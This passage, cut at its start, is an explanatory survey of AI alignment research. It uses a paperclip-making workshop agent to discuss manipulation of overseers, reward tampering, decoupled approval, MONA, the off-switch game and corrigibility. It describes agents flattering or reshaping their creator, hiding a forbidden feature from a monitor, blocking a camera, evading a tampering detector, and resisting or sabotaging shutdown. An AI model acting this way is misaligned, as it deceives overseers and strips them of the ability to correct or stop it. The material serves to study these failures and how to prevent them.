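4. The designers must therefore exclude approval that the agent gets by manipulation.
5. To exclude it, they need a test that separates manipulation from acceptable influence.
6. The test is either somebody's judgement or a written definition.
7. The agent can manipulate a person's judgement about manipulation too, which leads back to step 4. A written definition may be as incomplete as the objective that left out the vase.

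Approval here means the creator's actual judgement. Asking what he would say if he were fully informed only partly avoids the problem, because somebody still has to inform him.

The third step is that manipulation can take less time than good work. If an hour of careful work and a ten-second compliment raise the chance of approval equally, an agent that values its time will choose the compliment. Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, argues that any goal that depends on users gives an AI a default incentive to optimise the users as well. For example, an AI that follows instructions can expect more success if its users give it easier ones.

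Adding a test for manipulation does not remove the incentive to manipulate. Let A be 1 if the creator approves and 0 if not, and let M be 1 if the test finds no manipulation and 0 if it does. An agent that maximises the expected value of A × M has a reason to influence both numbers. If the creator decides M, then M is a second kind of approval, which the agent can also try to win.

### Where the chain of tests can lead

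A chain of tests, each checking the one before, can continue forever, loop back on itself, or stop at something fixed in advance. Philosophers call these three possibilities Agrippa's trilemma in arguments about how anyone can justify a belief.

An endless chain never produces a verdict, and even a long one uses up the creator's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as an AI system refers more actions to him. If the system refers too few, dangerous actions go through unseen. If it refers too many, he approves them without checking properly, so the safest referral rate is below 100%. The paper derives this result from the assumption that reviewers tire steadily, not from measurements of real people.

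A chain that returns to itself ends with the creator judging whether his own judgement is sound. He will probably say that nobody has manipulated him, even if the manipulation worked. If there is a 20% chance that the agent manipulated him, and he would deny it 95% of the time either way, the chance is still 20% after he denies it. The same problem arises with the AI that made Bob believe in conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues point out that relearning Bob's preferences from time to time may not help, because he now asks for more conspiracy theories.

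The chain can also stop at the creator's judgement on a particular day or at a written definition. The agent cannot change a past judgement, but any mistakes in it become permanent. With a written definition, the agent has no one to flatter, but it can search for forms of influence that the definition does not cover. The forum post *how to solve deception and still fail* warns that precise definitions of deception tend to leave out some of the ways things can go wrong.

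An incomplete definition may still cover everything a particular agent can do, so the argument does not prove that every test will fail. The quality of the available definitions therefore matters.

### Definitions of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts most definitions into three groups:

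- Manipulation bypasses reason. In an influential version, it is hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of.
- Manipulation is trickery. It leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or too much attention to something unimportant.
- Manipulation is pressure. It makes refusal costly without going as far as coercion.

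Each definition misses clear cases. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing and need not trick anyone. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago uses trickery but no pressure when he drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. The philosopher Robert Noggle tries to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake. In his view, the mistake caused by pressure is acting against one's own better judgement. Others, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, think no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture the concept.

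*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four features that a definition of manipulation by AI might include. An AI has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of it, and harmful if the person would have been better off without it. The paper reports difficulties with all four features and finds no consensus definition.

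More recent work on AI still defines manipulation in different ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and human autonomy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covertly steering a person towards an objective hidden from them. The second definition suits a chatbot that secretly promotes a product, but it fits the workshop badly. The creator knows that his agent seeks approval, because he gave it that objective, so even a covert trick to win his approval would not serve a hidden objective.

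### Four hard cases

The order in which the agent presents facts can change whether the creator approves. For example, the agent wants permission to move some shelves. It can say that the move will save an hour a day but may break the vase, or it can mention the vase first. Both explanations give the same true facts, but the creator agrees after hearing the first and refuses after hearing the second.

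No presentation is neutral, because one fact has to come first. Doctors face the same problem. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate, and even a doctor who gives both figures must start with one. Some defenders of such influence conclude that, because some order is unavoidable, choosing one deliberately is not manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a passenger on a crowded subway train who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door. The passenger's act is not excused by the fact that some bumping was unavoidable.

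The agent could toss a coin to choose the order in which it explains its plan. It would then not be choosing the order to win approval, but the creator's verdict would still depend on the coin. If hidden influence is manipulation even when unintended, both orders count as manipulation, and the agent has no acceptable way to explain its plan.

A capable agent can also exploit the order in which it presents facts much more than a person can. Ten facts can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. If only one order in 100,000 would persuade the creator to accept a bad plan, about 36 would succeed using only true statements.

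The creator is about to inspect the workshop when the agent truthfully tells him that his sister is ill. He leaves at once. He would have wanted to know, and the agent has not misled him, but it may have told him only to avoid the inspection.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues give a different example, in which someone mentions real plane crashes to stop another person from boarding a flight. This selection of facts can create a false impression of the danger, so a definition based on trickery can cover it. The news about the sister leaves no false impression about her. The creator's distress doesn't establish that the news is manipulative either, because graphic warnings about smoking also upset people and are not obviously manipulative.

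Defining manipulation by intent separates a caring agent from a scheming one, but there is no agreed way to measure an AI's intent. Training could also reward an agent for timing bad news in a way that avoids inspections, until it did this out of habit without planning to. A definition that requires intent would miss this habit, but dropping the requirement would make the definition cover accidents too.

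At the creator's request, the agent teaches him about pottery all winter, and it is open, truthful and patient throughout. By spring he cares more about handmade things and less about paperclips, so he approves of plans he would have refused in the autumn.

Some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that this would include an AI that chooses mathematics exercises, which is useful only because it changes what students believe. Banning only harmful influence would require somebody to decide whether the influence leaves the creator better off, and the answer may depend on whether they judge by his values in autumn or in spring.

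*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers treating such changes as people discovering what they wanted all along, so that an AI could aim at their informed preferences. This doesn't help if their informed preferences also change. The difficulty arises even without a teacher, because people's moral judgements can shift over time, as *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses. Developers need to know why the judgements changed, since giving more weight to the latest answers makes sense if people have thought further, but not if their answers vary at random.

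An agent can win approval by staying silent. Suppose the creator approves a plan to put the vase on the top shelf, and the agent has noticed a loose bracket but doesn't mention it. The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as the vice of trying too hard to influence others, and withholding helpful advice as the opposite vice. On that view, the agent's silence is a fault but not manipulation, even though it wins approval that the plan doesn't deserve. The agent cannot tell the creator everything, so it has to omit most facts and can choose which ones to omit.

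The table shows whether each definition would count the four cases as manipulation.

| Definition | Order chosen to win approval | News timed to avoid inspection | Teaching he asked for | Silence about the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if he cannot easily notice the effect | Only if a hidden purpose is enough | No | Yes, if silence counts as influence |
| Trickery | Only if one fact gets too much attention | No | No | Yes, if it leaves him with a false belief |
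| Pressure | No | No | No | No |
| Any intended change in the creator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm compared with the agent doing nothing | Only if the plan harms him | Only if missing the inspection harms him | Depends on which values count | No, if silence counts as doing nothing |

Designers could write a list of forbidden tactics instead of a general definition. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation by language models, includes written rules for 15 strategies. Its rule for "false urgency" covers phrases such as "must act immediately". An agent might use the same words to warn of a real fire, so whoever applies the rule has to judge whether the urgency is genuine. Even a written rule may therefore depend on a judgement that the agent can influence.

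### Preferences that an AI can influence

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues studied the problem of changing preferences mathematically. The usual model of sequential decisions, a Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a single reward function. They add the person's "cognitive state" θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their evaluations. The AI's action a can change both the world and the person, with probability

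T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s and θ are the present states of the world and the person, and s′ and θ′ are the next ones. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can be good by one and bad by another. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

The eight objectives that the researchers compared differ mainly in whose evaluation counts.

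| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can make early preferences permanent |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the AI | Cannot aim to improve on that course |
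| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no AI influence on how their preferences develop | Often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward influence, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers choose as correct | Requires a disputed moral choice |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have, none of which may rate the AI's policy below inaction | May leave only inaction |

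The researchers constructed small examples in which each of the eight objectives goes wrong, and found that all eight "either err towards causing undesirable AI influence, or are overly risk-averse". They concluded that a straightforward solution may not exist, but did not prove that every possible objective must fail. Their analysis assumes that the AI already knows all the person's possible reward functions and how they change, so better data alone would not remove the difficulty.

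A theorem about real-time reward covers a simple case in which the AI can change a person once, and the change is certain to work and can't be undone. If the person's average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, the AI will make the change whenever it plans far enough ahead. Suppose the AI can get at most 5 points a day from its creator's satisfaction as he is now. Changing him loses the AI 100 points, but it then gets 6 points a day. If it plans more than 100 days ahead, its total is higher if it changes him.

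A shorter planning horizon does not reliably prevent this. Clickbait can please a user at once but damage their trust later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead may choose it while one that looks further would not.

Judging everything by a person's initial preferences can also lead the AI to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become one and keeps him at it even after he comes to hate the life. The AI causes this change in his preferences even though it gains nothing from it. The same could happen to a creator whose agent follows only the judgement he made before the plan began.

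ParetoUD looks safer because it gives every version of the person a veto, including versions that the AI could create but never does. But if the workshop agent could turn its creator into someone who hates paperclips, that possible version of him could veto making ten clips today. A more persuasive agent could create more such versions, so ParetoUD would tend to leave it fewer acceptable plans.

A final example suggests that no general formula can determine which influence is acceptable. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI fitness trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to show Bob conspiracy theories. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, so a rule that uses only that structure must treat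 them alike, and it will get at least one wrong if the right answers differ.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that designers who model changing preferences must also decide which changes count as improvements. It proposes standards such as whether people endorse a change on reflection, and presents them as one possible set.

### Replies to the regress

People rely on doctors, lawyers and teachers without agreeing on a definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues see this as a reason for cautious optimism, because people usually help one another acceptably without a general theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

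This is good evidence that useful advice does not require a complete definition. It is weaker evidence about an agent that maximises approval, because most doctors also care about their patients' health. They are less tempted than such an agent to exploit gaps in a definition, and they can't search millions of ways to phrase a diagnosis. The reply therefore works best against the argument's first step, because it suggests that designers should not make approval the agent's whole aim.

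Another reply is that a long chain of checks may be harmless if each check leaves less error than the one before. If every check catches 70% of the manipulation that reaches it, four checks let through only 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. The creator can stop when the remainder is too small to matter. Recursive reward modelling, a proposed training method that *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes, has a similar structure. Models that predict human preferences help to train more capable models, which can then support the next round.

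The calculation assumes that each check catches the same share of the manipulations that reach it. If 5% of manipulations work by making the creator trust the agent completely, they may pass every check he makes, in which case adding more checks will never bring the share that gets through below 5%. An agent that searches for successful manipulations will also tend to find the ones that pass every check.

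Errors can also accumulate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies a chain in which a trusted weak AI helps to align a stronger one, which then helps to align one stronger still. The aim is to choose the number of steps that gives the whole chain the best chance of success, which is the product of the chances for each step. In an invented example, one large step succeeds 50% of the time. Two smaller steps with an 80% chance each succeed together 64% of the time, and four still smaller steps with an 88% chance each succeed together about 60% of the time, so two steps are best.

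Using several evaluators side by side has a related problem, which is that their errors can add up. Overman and Bayati prove that their impact penalty is wrong by at most 2 × Σσᵢ if each evaluator i's score is wrong by at most σᵢ. The factor of two arises because the penalty compares two scores and both can be wrong. With five evaluators, each accurate to within 0.05, the penalty could be wrong by as much as 0.5. The errors will often partly cancel, but an agent that searches for a low penalty may find actions for which they do not.

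A rough test may also be enough for an agent with limited powers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary idea of manipulation, but thinks an approximate one can identify the forms that governments should regulate. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence people object to, and whether that feature is a problem, instead of first defining manipulation. Rough tests can still miss cases, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that relying on covertness can backfire, even though it calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation.

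In the workshop, designers could write two fixed explanations of a plan and let the agent choose between them. If a bad plan would win approval 1% of the time with an explanation picked at random, it can win approval at most 2% of the time with the more persuasive one. An agent that writes its own explanations has no such limit, because it can keep searching until it finds one that wins approval. *Constructive Alignment* therefore recommends stronger requirements for systems that have more influence, last longer or adapt to each user.

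## Ways to end the regress and what each costs

To end the regress, designers have to base the agent's score on something the agent can't change or gains nothing by changing. Most of the candidates researchers have proposed still rely on the judgement the creator expresses in words or actions, but they differ in when he gives it and what it covers.

### Judging by present standards

An agent gains by changing its creator only if his later standards determine its later score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study a way to remove this gain, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent scores every future state by the reward function it has now. If Θₜ stands for the standards in force at time t, an ordinary agent maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world. At time k, Schmidhuber's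 agent instead maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Hibbard's revised design works on the same principle. People rate future outcomes by the values they hold now, so the agent gains nothing by sedating its creator.

The agent's behaviour also depends on what it expects to do after its standards change. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world. The designers want diamonds moved to a goal area, but the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks more highly. A user corrects the function if the agent passes him. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares.

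- An ordinary reward maximiser makes both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both.
- An agent that judges by present standards, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges by present standards, but plans as if it will always follow them, has no reason to avoid the user or touch the squares. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

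These deductions about ideal agents assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That may be true of a program on a computer, but a person also acts on the standards in his head. If the creator stopped caring about vases, he might also stop coming in to check on them, and the agent could then make more clips. The agent could therefore gain by changing him even when it judged the result by his old standards, so the method protects a stored copy of his standards better than it protects him.

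The stored copy also becomes outdated. The agent that ignores future corrections will accept a new version, but it doesn't prepare for one. If the creator says at noon that he will decide at one o'clock whether he wants clips or hooks, the agent may use up the wire on clips before then. Changing standards can also make it undo its own work, for example by carrying rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. The agent that foresees corrections avoids this waste by resisting them, which makes existing mistakes permanent. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether designers care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to change it.

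### Learning from evidence the agent cannot steer

Designers can let an agent keep learning what people want if its actions can't influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) explain the conditions for this using the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which a parent recommends. A child who has adopted a banker's standards values banking at 10, while a child who has adopted a doctor's standards values medicine at 1.

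- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning process is riggable. The choice of whom to ask changes which standards the child should expect to adopt, so the child asks the mother.
- If each parent independently has an even chance of giving either answer, the process is unriggable. Each answer has a probability of one half whomever the child asks. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice still determines the result.
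- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. The right standards depend only on a fact about the world, and asking a parent reveals that fact without affecting it.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

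With a riggable process, an agent may even accept a loss by every standard it could adopt. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because asking yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, more than the 1 point from becoming a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where the agent could fetch money, worth 10 points to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move subtracted 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask either. Until it asked, it gave each career half the weight, so it valued the money at 5 and went straight to it. It scored 4.9 by its own weighting but −0.1 by the mother's answer. An agent with an uninfluenceable process fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

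That agent used the answer it would have received under a fixed default policy of walking to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an agent is told to follow whatever instructions are in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write those instructions itself. If it must instead follow the instructions that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, writing its own achieves nothing.

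In the workshop, the agent could follow the wishes its creator would have had at noon if it had stayed off all morning. The agent can't change those wishes by flattering him, but they also won't reflect good reasons that come up because of its work. Suppose he sees the agent about to throw out the cracked vase and tells it that the vase was his mother's. If the agent had been off, he would have had no reason to mention the vase, so the agent may ignore him. Everitt and colleagues warn that such agents can disregard real corrections in this way.

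Making a learning process unriggable also conflicts directly with letting people improve it. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to settle much of the process in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the action that might corrupt the creator's feedback from the action he judges. Their agent learns in three steps:

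1. It draws two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both.
2. It carries out one and asks its creator about the other.
3. His answer makes the action it asked about more or less likely in future.

Suppose the workshop agent is equally likely to do honest work, which its creator rates 1, or to press a button, which he rates 0 but which adds 10 to any rating the agent receives. If he rates the action the agent takes, it receives 1 for work and 10 for the button, so it learns to press the button. If the agent instead draws the action it takes and the action it asks about separately, it presses the button half the time whichever action it asks about. The average rating is then 1 + 5 = 6 for work and 0 + 5 = 5 for the button. Work stays ahead by one point however large the bonus is, because the bonus raises both averages equally.

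Agents in the test collected apples in a simulated three-dimensional world. The distance between two blocks encoded each item of feedback, so an agent could change the feedback by moving the blocks. The approval came from a network that had learned the task from uncorrupted rewards, so the results do not show how well people would judge the actions.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward for the task |
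|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval and making the agent consider only its next action. Separating the two actions reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The detector worked well on agents trained without it, but the agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes, as one would expect from an agent searching for gaps in a fixed test.

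The guarantee assumes that tampering raises the rating of every action equally. A compliment that puts the creator in a generous mood may do that, but an argument that locked doors are safer raises his opinion of locking doors in particular. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and say their assumption is too strong for many real settings. Much persuasion favours particular actions in this way, so the method protects the channel that carries the creator's judgement better than it protects the judgement itself.

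It also makes his job harder, since he has to judge actions whose results he will not see. He could instead rate each action before the agent takes it, which prevents that action from corrupting its own rating, but he would then have to give a rating before every step.

### Approving steps instead of results

Decoupled approval builds on the approval-directed agents that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. At each step, such an agent takes the action it expects its creator to rate most highly. The creator's rating already takes the action's later effects into account, so the agent doesn't need to plan for later ratings and has no reason to act now to make the creator easier to please later.

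Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a related training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". "Myopic" means that training considers only the reward for the current step. That reward is

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is any immediate reward for action a in situation s, and r_A is the creator's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also add the rewards for all the steps that follow.

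In an invented example, the workshop agent can spend the morning labelling shelves or turning a camera towards the wall. Its creator rates labelling 0.6 and moving the camera 0.5, because the agent tells him the light is better there. In the afternoon the agent can earn 0.7 if the camera is pointed at it and 1.0 if it isn't. Ordinary training adds the morning and afternoon scores, so it favours moving the camera by 1.5 to 1.3. MONA judges the morning's choice only by the creator's rating, so it favours labelling shelves by 0.6 to 0.5, even though the creator hasn't recognised the trick.

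Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, in two of them.

In the programming experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced easy tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better results on separate, more thorough tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had instructed the model to program badly at first so that training had something to improve.

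In the loan test, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the new version. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The models trained by each method learned to avoid penalties from a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. But the ordinarily trained model hid the nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, that model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

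The third setting was a grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so an agent could block the camera and score with two boxes. The team released data from a version with a neural network, in which the ordinary agent used this trick 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

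The approval must not depend on how the agent's actions turn out. In another version of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model made the decision from each rewritten application, and its score served as the approval for the rewriting. The trained model again learned to pass on the nationality, this time to the copy. A creator who rates steps only in advance therefore can't use evidence of whether they worked.

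Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when a program has to learn to predict approval. The paper's contrast between 91.5% and zero comes from the original team's data, so it is not an independent replication. In Heath's own short training runs, the best agent with learned approval trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. It never used the camera trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Because it usually did neither, it provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

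MONA removes the reward for influencing later approval, but not for influencing approval of the current step. Farquhar and colleagues prove both points in a simple causal model, and say that MONA can't eliminate sycophancy within a single reply. The agent can still win approval for turning the camera if it describes the plan persuasively enough. Shorter steps give it less opportunity to persuade, but a more capable agent may need only a very short step to do harm.

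MONA also loses good ideas that the creator cannot recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to teach an agent such a move. An agent trained with MONA can still improve on human performance, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing it. But in 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, for which they thought monitoring and correcting bad behaviour would usually be enough.

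### Making the agent uncertain

An agent that wants what its creator wants, but isn't sure what that is, has a reason to consult him. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide whether to let it act.

Suppose the workshop agent has a plan for the shelves, and it assigns probability 0.6 to the plan being worth 10 to the creator and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the creator knows whether the plan is good, waiting for his decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because he will stop a bad plan. The agent therefore has a reason to leave him able to use the switch.

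The calculation changes if he sometimes makes mistakes. Let p be the probability that the plan is good and e the probability that he makes the wrong decision. For p above one half, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e), so the agent waits only if

e < 1 − p

In words, it defers only while its creator is less likely to be wrong than it is.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if he is never wrong | Value of waiting if he is wrong 3% of the time |
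|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.97 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.6 |

Uncertainty about what its creator wants also reduces an AI's incentive to manipulate him, since a manipulated creator is a poor source of information about his own wishes. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, an agent learning about someone's true wishes has a reason to influence the evidence only to make it more informative. Such an agent could still use unpleasant methods, such as interrogating its creator by force.

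Critics object that deference ends once the agent has learned enough. At 99% confidence, the agent in the table gains by bypassing a creator who is wrong 3% of the time. If its confidence is justified, bypassing him is better by his own standards, because he would sometimes block plans he would have liked. But people want an off-switch mainly for cases where the agent's confidence isn't justified.

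Everitt and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Ryan Carey in warning that an agent with a faulty model of its creator may wrongly dismiss his corrections. Suppose he reaches for the switch when the agent is 99% sure that its plan is good. If it thinks he has a 3% chance of making the wrong decision, it can work out how likely the plan now is to be bad:

(0.01 × 0.97) / (0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 0.25

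The agent is still about 75% sure that he is mistaken, so it would prefer to carry on. Further objections might change that, provided its model allows for the possibility that the plan is bad. But suppose he hates the noise and the designers never listed noise among the things he might care about. If the plan is good under every possibility they did list, the agent assigns zero probability to the plan being bad, and no number of objections can raise that probability.

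The agent cannot easily correct such a model from experience, because it never observes what its creator wants. Designers have to tell it how the creator's words and actions relate to his wishes. That description may be wrong or may not cover a creator whose judgement the agent has already influenced.

Later work has made the conditions for deference more precise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for deference to a person who isn't fully rational, but doesn't prove that it is sufficient. According to research cited in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), giving the person more information can make the robot less likely to defer, because its decision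 to wait also conveys information.

A more basic objection is that the game assumes the robot already aims to satisfy the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving an AI this aim is itself a difficult open problem. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to stop when it learns that its creator dislikes a plan.

### Indifference and corrigibility

Some researchers want an agent to accept correction whether or not it thinks its creator is right. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called such an agent "corrigible". Their requirements include that the agent shut down when someone presses a button, that it neither prevent nor cause the press, that it make sure any agents it builds are corrigible too, and that it otherwise pursue its normal goal. They found it difficult to write a utility function that met all these requirements.

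One approach is to compensate the agent for being switched off. Suppose the workshop agent expects a utility of 0.98 if it keeps working and 0 if its creator switches it off at noon. If the designers add 0.98 to its utility whenever he switches it off, it expects 0.98 either way and has no reason to stop him or talk him out of it.

The compensation has to be exactly right. If the agent's prospects fall to 0.90 because the wire is poor, a fixed compensation of 0.98 gives it a reason to provoke him into pressing the button. Even with perfect compensation, it has no reason to keep the button working. If the button's cable lies across its path and stepping over it would lower the agent's prospects by 0.001, the agent will cut the cable. Soares and colleagues also wanted agents to preserve and repair such safety measures, which indifference doesn't achieve. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes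 building an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that compare only outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent prefers ten clips to nine if it stops in the evening, and five to four if it stops at noon, but has no preference between stopping at noon and stopping in the evening. If locking the door meant making one fewer clip in either case, the agent would leave it open. But if locking the door also kept out draughts and let the agent make an extra clip in either case, it would lock the door to get the extra clip, and its creator would still be shut out.

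Designers could instead make staying correctable part of the goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks several safety objectives above the task, including leaving the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. The task matters only when choosing among plans that do equally well on those objectives. The paper proves that, in a single-step setting, the best policy meets the paper's conditions for corrigibility and then does as well as it can on the task. But because the safety objectives have absolute priority, a tiny difference in the chance of a successful shutdown could make the agent do nothing.

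*Corrigibility Transformation* describes how to modify any goal so that an agent shuts down when asked, neither prevents nor causes the request, and otherwise keeps working. It also extends the method to new agents that the agent creates. This would help when an agent has the wrong goal, but it doesn't improve the goal. A corrigible paperclip maximiser can still break the vase before anyone tells it to stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* argues that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting people, or benefit them without being corrigible.

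*The Veto Variable* describes Christiano's argument that training could plausibly produce corrigibility directly, as a stable trait, by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. But an agent rewarded only for deference that people observe may learn to defer only while they are watching.

With an off-switch, the chain ends at whether the creator presses it, which is simpler than his opinion. But he has to know when to press it, and much of what he knows may come from the agent. An agent indifferent to shutdown has no reason to deceive him to stay on, but it also has no reason to tell him about the loose bracket above the vase. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule that agents must never cause a shutdown request, because people might want an agent to encourage shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. That would allow the agent to influence its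 creator's decision, so somebody would have to decide which influence was acceptable.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Where the chain stops | Incentive it removes | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present standards | A stored copy of what the creator wants now | Making his later standards easier to satisfy | Changing him so that he acts differently, and in some versions resisting updates |
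| Uninfluenceable learning | Facts that the agent's actions cannot change | Steering what it learns about his wishes | Learning faster by unpleasant means |
| Decoupled approval | His rating of an action drawn separately | Raising all ratings at once | Persuading him to favour a particular action |
| Approval of each step | His forecast of whether the step will help | Preparing now to influence later ratings | Misleading him about the current step |
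| Uncertainty | His true wishes, which the agent must infer | Disabling a useful source of information | Overruling him once it feels sure |
| Indifference or corrigibility | A shutdown request or other correction | Resisting correction in order to continue | Side effects before the correction, and neglect of the switch if it is only indifferent |

Designers can combine some of these approaches. Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns from evidence it can't steer but plans as if nobody will ever change its learning process. It could prepare for several things its creator might want, and would have no reason to stop him from replacing that process if it went wrong. Farquhar and colleagues recommend pairing MONA with methods that help people judge individual steps, because MONA doesn't prevent a single step from misleading them.
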